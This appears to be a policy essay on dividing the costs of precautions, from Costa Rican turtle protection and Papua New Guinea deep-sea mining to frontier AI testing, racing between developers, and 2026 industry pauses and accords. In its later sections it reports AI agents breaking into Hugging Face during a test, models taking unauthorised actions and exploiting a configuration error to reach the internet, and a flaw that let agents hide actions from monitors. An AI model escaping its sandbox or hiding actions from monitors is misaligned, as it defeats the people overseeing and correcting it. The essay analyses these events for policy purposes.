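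If anything, the Limón fishermen had a better claim. The Sea Turtle Conservancy reports that the government could issue up to 30 permits a year for the legal hunt, and that all of them went to fishermen from Limón. So the group that seems to have gone without help included the people who had hunted legally. The Conservancy later worked with the fishermen on an ecotourism project to replace their income, with money from American government agencies and foundations. They finished planning it in 2002, three years after the ban.

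Green turtle nesting at Tortuguero rose for decades, but *Recent decline of green turtle Chelonia mydas nesting trend at Tortuguero* (2023) finds that it began to decline in 2008. The Sea Turtle Conservancy attributes much of the decline to hunters who take thousands of adults each year off the Miskito Coast, where the Costa Rican ban does not apply. Costa Ricans are therefore paying to protect turtles that hunters elsewhere can still catch, however fairly the country divides the cost among its own people.

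### Deep-sea mining off Papua New Guinea

The second case is Solwara 1, a project to mine copper and gold from the floor of the Bismarck Sea. Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian-listed company, planned it with the government of Papua New Guinea. Coastal communities depend on this sea for food and income, and critics warned that mining could damage both. Nautilus expected revenues of more than $1 billion, of which about $41 million would go to the government in taxes, duties and royalties. A fund for local health and education would receive about $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of revenues.

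Stabell and Steel conclude that the cost of precautions should stay with the risk initiators, Nautilus and the government of Papua New Guinea, because neither had a right to mine that would justify shifting the cost to others. The ability-to-pay principle doesn't excuse the government, even though the country is fairly poor. That principle exists to protect the worst off, who in this case are the citizens, and Stabell and Steel doubt that government revenue from the mine would reach them. They leave the split between Nautilus and the government to negotiation.

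Later events exposed a difficulty with this answer. As Devpolicy's *How PNG lost US$120 million and the future of deep-sea mining* (2020) recounts, Nautilus ran out of money before it mined anything, and its creditors voted to liquidate it in 2019. The government had borrowed to buy its stake and lost more than $120 million. It tried to recover some of this as a creditor, but a Canadian court held that it had been a partner. The government lost this money on a bad investment, not a precaution, but charging the two risk initiators for precautions would have been difficult for the same reason, since Nautilus had no money left and the government could pay only with public funds. Stabell and Steel can assign responsibility to the government and not its citizens, but the citizens still lose when the government pays.

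The government declared a moratorium on deep-sea mining in 2019. In July 2025 the prime minister, James Marape, said that no mining would proceed until comprehensive studies of marine life were complete (PINA, *Ban on deep-sea mining remains*, 2025). Under Risk-Initiator Pays, the project's new owner, Deep Sea Mining Finance, should pay for those studies. But until September 2026, local landowners, whom the precautions were meant to protect, were paying to find out what the risk was. *A Court Win for Transparency in Papua New Guinea* (Lowrey, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against the industry, reports that they have been in court since 2019 to obtain the project's licence and environmental permit. That September the Supreme Court dismissed an official attempt to block the release of these documents and ordered the environmental authority to pay the landowners' legal costs.

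### A mandatory test of frontier AI models

Suppose a law required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to have each new model independently tested for dangerous abilities and to wait for the results before releasing it. Someone would have to pay for the tests and the delay.

Developers are the clearest risk initiators, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Chip suppliers make the training possible, but they sell the same chips for harmless uses and know much less about the model. The case for charging them as beneficiaries is stronger, because they profit from every large training run. Investors already share the developer's costs through lower profits, so a separate charge would make them pay twice. Deployers, the companies that build models into their own products, can create new risks. If a bank connected a model to its payment system,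 or a software company removed a model's safeguards, that company should pay for the extra testing.

Stabell and Steel want initiators to pay in proportion to their contribution to the risk, but nobody can measure that contribution for AI. A regulator could charge developers according to the computing power they use, but a model that used less could be more dangerous if its developer had protected it badly.

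The beneficiaries of the activity include customers, companies that save money by using AI, and any patients it helps to cure, while the precaution benefits almost everyone. A cyberattack or an epidemic could cross borders, so the tests would protect people abroad who have no vote on the law. They would also protect people not yet born, who cannot pay now, although a government could leave them part of the bill by borrowing to fund the tests. Stabell and Steel also mention the non-identity problem. A policy can change which people are born, so it is hard to say that it made any particular one of them better off.

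For a large developer, the cost should mostly stay at the first level. It can afford a test, and freedom to do business is a much weaker reason for shifting costs to others than the fishermen's need to make a living. Its best argument is that other people should contribute because the benefits of AI will be very widely shared, as Amodei expects. In response to a similar argument about industrialisation, Shue replied that poor countries had mostly been charged for whatever benefits they received. AI customers likewise pay for the service, but some people gain from AI without paying a developer, such as patients who recover thanks to publicly funded research. This supports some contribution from general taxation, for example to run the agency that sets the tests.

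It is harder to decide what small developers should pay. If a test costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a startup with $20 million pays a quarter. If their models are equally dangerous, both owe the same amount under Risk-Initiator Pays, but ability to pay favours helping the startup. Lawmakers could exempt the startup from the test, but then the people its model endangers would face a greater risk. It would be fairer to require the test and let a public fund pay part of the bill. The fund should first check who owns the startup, because a company with little revenue may have very rich investors. However, the subsidy would weaken the startup's incentive to avoid dangerous projects, which is one reason for charging initiators.

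A testing law in the United States might delay a poorer country's access to a model, even though that country's people did little to create the risk. A clinic there might have used the model in place of specialists it does not have, whereas a hospital in Boston would lose only a convenience. The test also protects the poorer country, so as a beneficiary it might have to pay something, but only after the developers and their customers. Under Shue's third principle, however, people who lack essentials should bear none of the burden. If the delay leaves them worse off, richer countries should compensate them, perhaps by paying for the clinic's access once the model has passed. Richer countries should also pay for any tests the poorer country has to run itself.

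Shue's first principle, about past advantages, is harder to apply to AI than to the climate. Industrialised countries had already damaged the atmosphere, while most of the harm people fear from AI has not happened. Developers could owe something for past incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but any obligation to pay for a catastrophe that may never occur has to be based on the risk alone.

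### Who finally pays

A company that the law charges for precautions may pass some of the cost on to its customers. Suppose the tests and the monitoring that the law requires afterwards cost a developer $60 million a year, or $6 for each of its 10 million customers. Its rivals face similar costs, and it raises its annual price from $240 to $244. If hardly any customers leave, those who stay pay about $40 million of the cost and the owners pay about $20 million. Business customers may in turn raise their own prices.

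A developer that took the same precaution voluntarily could pass on less of the cost, because its customers could switch to rivals that had not raised their prices. Companies tend to pass on costs that rise with each customer, such as monitoring. A test costs the same whether a model has a thousand customers or ten million. The owners may absorb that cost at first, because a company that could have made more money by raising its price would probably have done so already. But companies that cannot recover the cost will eventually leave the market or never enter, and prices may rise as competition falls.

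The OECD intended polluters to pass on the cost of preventing pollution, so that prices would reflect it and people would buy less of whatever caused the pollution. In Stabell and Steel's terms, a price rise moves part of the cost from the risk initiators to the beneficiaries of the activity, without anyone checking whether the conditions for moving it are met. The developer still has a reason to find a cheaper or safer design, since it pays the remaining $20 million and may lose sales. But a student pays the same extra $4 as a law firm, so the outcome may be unfair even if the law charged a company that could easily afford the cost.

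Governments can correct some of this without exempting the company. Stabell and Steel cite the carbon tax in British Columbia, where households below a certain income receive a tax credit to compensate them. The tax still discourages pollution because the credit does not make fuel cheaper.

### When to compensate the losers

Under Stabell and Steel's framework, the fishermen deserved compensation but Nautilus did not. The fishermen lost their livelihoods, and those at Limón had held legal permits. Nautilus stood to lose a profitable opportunity it had no right to. A large AI developer whose launch is delayed by six weeks is more like Nautilus. Government compensation would give developers less reason to avoid dangerous projects and would insure investors against a loss they could have foreseen when they bought their shares.

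Some people who lose out from a precaution have stronger claims to compensation. Stabell and Steel draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that someone prevented from doing what they have a right to do may be owed compensation. The Limón fishermen could make this argument, and so could a startup that built its business on an official licence and had to close because the government withdrew it. The startup's employees could make it too, if they had no savings and no say in the risks the company took.

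Money is not always the best form of compensation. People who defend computer systems, for example, would regain part of what they lose from the delay if they had supervised early access to a model during testing. Patients are the hardest to compensate because nobody can identify which of them lost out, so nobody can pay them or their families. A government could spend more on medical research instead, but this would help later patients, not those who died because of the delay.

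Compensation can also go to the people whom a risky activity endangers. *Equity and Compensation* describes how two researchers who study where to put hazardous facilities disagree about whether such payments can replace reducing the risk. Howard Kunreuther argues that they can. Roger Kasperson replies that money cannot restore people to their condition before the hazard existed, so regulators should first reduce the hazard as far as is practicable. Kasperson's view applies better to catastrophic risks, since a developer could not pay everyone in the world to accept the danger, and many people might die before the money could help them.

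### When people dispute the risk

Stabell and Steel's framework applies after someone has decided to take a precaution, and it depends on agreement that there is a risk. A sceptical developer can accept every principle in it and still refuse to pay. If AI poses no danger of catastrophe, the developer has initiated no risk and the test has no beneficiaries. The developer might ask for compensation as the victim of a useless rule. Costa Rica's fisheries authority took a similar position when it said nobody had proved a threat of extinction.

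This disagreement most weakens the moral argument for charging developers first, because that argument depends on how much they contribute to the risk. A developer that sees almost no chance of catastrophe will think it should pay almost none of the cost. The practical argument is less affected, because the developer knows its model best and can usually prepare it for testing more cheaply than anyone else, however dangerous the model is. But this shows only that the developer should organise the test. A sceptical developer could agree to do so and bill the people who asked for it. Whether the law may make the developer pay anyway depends on what justifies exposing others to possible harm.

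### The price of forgone benefits

People also have to know how large a burden is to divide it fairly. Stabell and Steel acknowledge that losses of different kinds are hard to compare, a difficulty philosophers call the index problem, but consider it less pressing when the costs are economic. With AI, the largest burden of a precaution may not be financial.

Suppose the model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, and testing delays the treatment by six weeks. About 1,150 people die because of the delay. At $6.1 million per statistical life, this is a loss of $7 billion, more than a hundred times the $60 million that the developer spends on tests and monitoring. Patients then bear nearly all of the cost, even though the law requires the developer to pay. But nobody knows how likely the model is to lead to such a treatment. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected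 loss from delay is $7 million, and the developer and its customers bear most of the cost.

Risk-Initiator Pays does little to address the patients' loss, because a developer can pay for a test but cannot take on the harm patients suffer when a treatment arrives too late. Ashford (2005), in *Implementing the Precautionary Principle*, would replace conventional cost-benefit analysis with an analysis of trade-offs based on equity and justice. This would at least show that patients and shareholders lose different things, but officials would still have to decide how many weeks of delayed treatment a given reduction in risk is worth.

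The answer also depends on how officials compare people living at different times. The delay harms today's patients, while much of the protection may go to people living decades from now. At a discount rate of 7%, saving a life in twenty years counts for about a quarter as much as saving one today. Officials who weigh both lives equally can justify asking today's patients to wait about four times as long for the same protection.

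## How far can voluntary self-restraint go?

A developer that accepts a duty to pay for precautions can start paying before a law requires it. How much it will pay depends partly on how much of the possible loss would fall on its owners. In the earlier example, a $2 billion precaution that cuts the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.2% a year, if everyone's losses count. The shareholders of a developer worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, because limited liability protects the rest of their property. For them, *r* × *L* is a tenth of $500 billion, or $50 billion, so the break-even probability is $2 billion divided by $50 billion, or 4% a year.

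Between 0.2% and 4%, the precaution is worth its cost to society but not to the company. At 1%, it is worth $10 billion a year to society but only $0.5 billion to the shareholders, who pay the full $2 billion. The company would need other reasons worth $1.5 billion to take the precaution voluntarily. A reputation for safety would be enough if it brought in an extra $3 billion of sales a year at a profit margin of 50%. A company that expects regulation may also act early so that it can adapt at its own speed, or so that lawmakers copy what it already does. Its managers may simply think it wrong to endanger other people, though shareholders can replace them if acting on that belief reduces profits too much.

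Smaller companies have even less financial reason to take the precaution. A startup worth $5 billion would lose money on it even if a catastrophe were certain, since a tenth of $5 billion is only $0.5 billion.

### Two competing developers

Competition makes restraint harder still. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each worth $500 billion and both estimate a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe. Either can take the $2 billion precaution, and each precaution removes a tenth of the original danger to both companies. One precaution is therefore worth 3% × 0.1 × $500 billion, or $1.5 billion a year, to each company. A developer that takes it alone also loses $3 billion a year in profits to its rival. The table shows each company's yearly gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with a year in which neither takes the precaution.

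| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A +1, B +1 | A −3.5, B +4.5 |
| A races | A +4.5, B −3.5 | A 0, B 0 |

If both restrain themselves, each gets $3 billion worth of protection for $2 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B restrains itself, A gains $4.5 billion by racing instead of $1 billion, and if B races, A breaks even instead of losing $3.5 billion. The same is true of B, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would remain one even if no customers switched, because A would gain $1.5 billion if only B paid for precautions, compared with $1 billion if both paid.

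The result depends on what the companies believe. If they put the probability of a catastrophe above 10% a year, each would restrain itself even if the others did not, because its own precaution would be worth more than the $5 billion it cost in spending and lost profits.

A conditional promise can change the choice. Each company might promise to restrain itself as long as the other does. If each can see what the other is doing, neither can get the 4.5 for long. Suppose the agreement ends for good once either company catches the other cheating. A company that cheats for a year before its rival notices gains an extra $3.5 billion, then loses $1 billion in every later year, so cheating pays unless the agreement would have lasted at least another three and a half years. If inspectors catch it after three months, it gains only about $0.9 billion and loses that much within a year of being caught.

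The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint only if there are later years in which to retaliate. Amodei and others worry that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A developer that expected to reach that point first might decide that a few months' lead was worth more than any future cooperation. The number of companies also matters, since one that stays outside the agreement benefits from everyone else's restraint. Competition law also generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

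Governments face the same choices as the two companies. If the United States and China both slowed down, both would be safer, but each would gain by continuing while the other waited. Arms control shows how much verification can matter. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no routine inspections, and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles, almost 2,700 in total by 1991. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because a dangerous training run can look from the outside like any other work in a data centre. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for international coordination.

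### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more careful. He calls this the race to the top, and Anthropic's founders built their strategy on it. A careful company shows that a safety practice is feasible and publishes its methods for others to copy. Recruits and customers reward the company, and its rivals adopt the practice to keep up. Amodei says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

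In the two-developer example, restraint would be the better choice for A if recruits and customers made restraint worth an extra $3.5 billion a year. A reward that large might easily cover the cost of publishing a safety policy but is less likely to cover a long delay. The reward may also shrink once every company has adopted the practice, although a company that then dropped it would stand out.

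Some of the history fits Amodei's account. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Other leading developers then published their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the policy also had a political aim, since regulators would find it easier to require a practice that many developers had already adopted. The voluntary policies could become a floor for regulation if political will was strong, but they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

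The main objection is that a careful company at the frontier also speeds up the race. Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also accelerates the whole field. thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards both safety and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. thezvi also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

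Anthropic has not slowed down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. The estimate doesn't show how Anthropic has affected the wider field, because nobody knows how fast other developers would have moved without it. Anthropic's researchers might have done the same work elsewhere with fewer safeguards, or its competitors might have felt less pressure to keep up.

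### The biologists' pause of 1974

Biologists restrained themselves in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacteria found in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that would add DNA from animal viruses. Several signatories were leaders in the field and were giving up their own head start.

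As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with laboratory safeguards matched to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned their recommendations into official guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding. Private companies had no legal duty to follow them, though many said they would.

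The pause delayed work at a small number of laboratories by about seven months, and delayed the riskiest experiments for longer. Most of these laboratories relied on public money, so a few funders could enforce the rules that followed. Their scientists also expected to publish their results, so they had little to gain from breaking the rules in secret. There was little commercial pressure, since Genentech, the first major company based on the technique, did not exist until April 1976.

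Competition soon strained the guidelines. In 1977, when several laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene, a group at the University of California, San Francisco used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Frontier developers have competed like this from the start, with far more money involved and much of their research secret.

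### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. The government set up no system to check compliance, so outside researchers had to work from public documents. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average was little more than half. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Neither the public nor a rival deciding whether to match a company could tell whether a zero meant that it had done nothing or that it had published nothing about what it did.

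The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish their plans before a summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. The scores measure only the written plans, and a company could behave better or worse than its plan. But a vague threshold makes it difficult to tell whether a company has crossed it.

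Anthropic weakened some of its promises as they came due. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safety standards, by the time it built a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Obsolete reported the change, and Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published its revisions.

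In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, which was to stop training any model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new policy allowed more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise* quotes the policy as explaining that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

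This is the −3.5 in the table, with lost influence over safety added to the lost profits. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's rivals could use it too, and if they all did, nobody would ever pause. Anthropic could have kept a conditional promise to stop if the others did. That promise would have put it at little disadvantage while they continued, and would have given them a commitment to match.

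### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless gave up more in 2026 than in the years when their promises were stricter. In April Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports Amodei as saying that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos models. About two months later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. No outsider could measure how much of the lead Anthropic had lost.

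OpenAI's pause in the summer followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also halted research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet, and restarted them one at a time as they met new security rules. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Some of the controls remained after the pause ended. If monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the work. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, so it continues to pay for the extra computing.

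Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, checked part of this system and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

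Anthropic also paused some of its training during the summer, after its models had taken unauthorised actions in security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and that it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The reassigned teams had to meet security targets before returning to their old jobs. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) observed that both companies were slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping.

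In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It published an account of the tests three weeks later, but it did not need anyone's permission to restart.

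OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI made the decision on the eve of its annual developer conference. Research on later models continued. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes how, by November, OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and of a stronger internal model. Shelving a model protects the public from that model, but it does not slow a race between companies if they keep building more capable ones in private.

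### The call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how a dangerous AI might deceive people or attack computers. Developers can now study such behaviour directly, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

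Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that he called giving independent evaluators an employee's access "a great idea" and wrote, "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said developers should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel.

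New models kept appearing after the essay. Ten days after it was published, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On 9 November Anthropic released two more models, which it called its most powerful to date, though it restricted one to approved organisations. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing", Freedom Bunker reported. This is consistent with the essay, in which Amodei said he did not want to halt training or technical progress. But neither company had published the schedule it would have followed without pacing, so outsiders could not tell how much either had slowed down.

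### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification that mutual restraint requires. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason not to upset that developer, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

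In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called this a real step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. METR did produce a report that was uncomfortable for Anthropic, which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check all of METR's reasons for concern.

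OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research would send six people for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce would spend six weeks assessing the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire would study what happens inside the models. Apollo could publish two reports. OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

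These investigations are useful but much narrower than Altman's pledge. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader investigation than the one OpenAI accepted. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. They may have had a grievance, but the published terms support them on access. Amodei's example led a rival to adopt a weaker version of the practice within about two months, so the race to the top worked only in part.

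### The White House accord and common limits

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to do four things:

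- monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking;
- have an internal team check that the controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

The accord brought in companies that had resisted calls to slow down. Zuckerberg signed it and called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies may have signed because it committed them to so little. They did not promise to delay anything, and several already had much of the monitoring in place. The accord named no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different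 standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that turning the four steps into law might later make sense.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a firmer agreement on 22 November. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit on capability until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit. This is a conditional promise like the one between A and B, and it needs a measurement that rivals can compare. Pachocki suggested starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. A model that has narrowed the next piece down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10.

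OpenAI published its own perplexity results, although they gave competitors a clearer idea of its progress. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, supported the effort and released a figure for one of his company's models on the same test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). So the proposal had led to a small matching disclosure within days. But perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far more capable model.

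Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Altman endorsed the idea, but no company had yet agreed to stop at any particular point.

### Anthropic's delay and the position in December 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The largest item was a six-week delay to its next training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a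 three-month lead.

Critics thought Anthropic was presenting an ordinary delay as a sacrifice. One commentator on X wrote that the company had missed its schedule and now wanted a law to make its competitors wait. Anthropic's account has some support, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in late October. As Freedom Bunker acknowledges, the prospectus said that Anthropic had postponed the training run by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than an essay. It confirms the delay and the reason the company gave investors, but not whether the run would otherwise have started on time.

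Anthropic also stopped new frontier models from helping to develop their successors for 14 days after training, except in safety work. This is meant to give people time to study a model before it influences the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same. It also gives those rivals a reason to be suspicious, since a longer wait would most hurt whichever company was moving fastest.

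The delay was still in force in early December. Anthropic planned to begin training in January but said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough. It was also holding back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. Its outside evaluators were working under short pilot agreements, and the White House accord remained voluntary. Congress was considering several bills but had not agreed on which ideas should become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

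Other developers kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within a point of OpenAI's Astra on one index of model performance. Chinese developers had released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month that year, and none of them had signed the White House accord.

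## What justifies making people who doubt the risk pay?

Voluntary restraint limits only the developers who choose it. A government needs a binding rule to restrain the others, and that rule will bind some people who have studied the danger and decided it is not real.

Suppose the head of an AI company has studied the arguments and test results and concluded that her models have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe. A new law makes her pay $5 million to test each model and wait six weeks before releasing it. If she refuses, the government can fine her and eventually close the company. Her loss is certain, and nobody can show her anyone the delay protects. Even Amodei, who wants laws of this kind, admits that people like her may be right. She asks how her case differs from that of unbelievers taxed to fund public prayers because their government believes prayer prevents earthquakes.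 Most people would think that tax wrong, however sincere the government's belief and however many people an earthquake might kill.

Politicians have made a similar complaint. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), members of Congress from California opposed the state's SB 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules based on science.

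### What serious sceptics believe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that extinction forecasts measure anything, have also written the most developed sceptical account of AI as a whole. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but other companies still have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from them.

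Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think that problems like this stop institutions from quickly handing important decisions to AI, which gives regulators time to respond.

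Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about loss of control. An AI system needs power to cause a catastrophe, and people decide how much power to give it. It would have to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored the traffic laws, its owner would shut it down before it could seize the world's resources to make more.

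This argument assumes that early trials will expose a dangerous system. Amodei points out that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault that arises in training may not appear in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. They also think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. This view is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. A sceptic could answer that an agent with a route to the internet is effectively deployed already, and that ordinary computer security should have contained it.

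Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Research might do the same for AI. But if astronomers had needed to launch a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid before they finished measuring its path, a 2% chance of impact would have been a good reason to launch.

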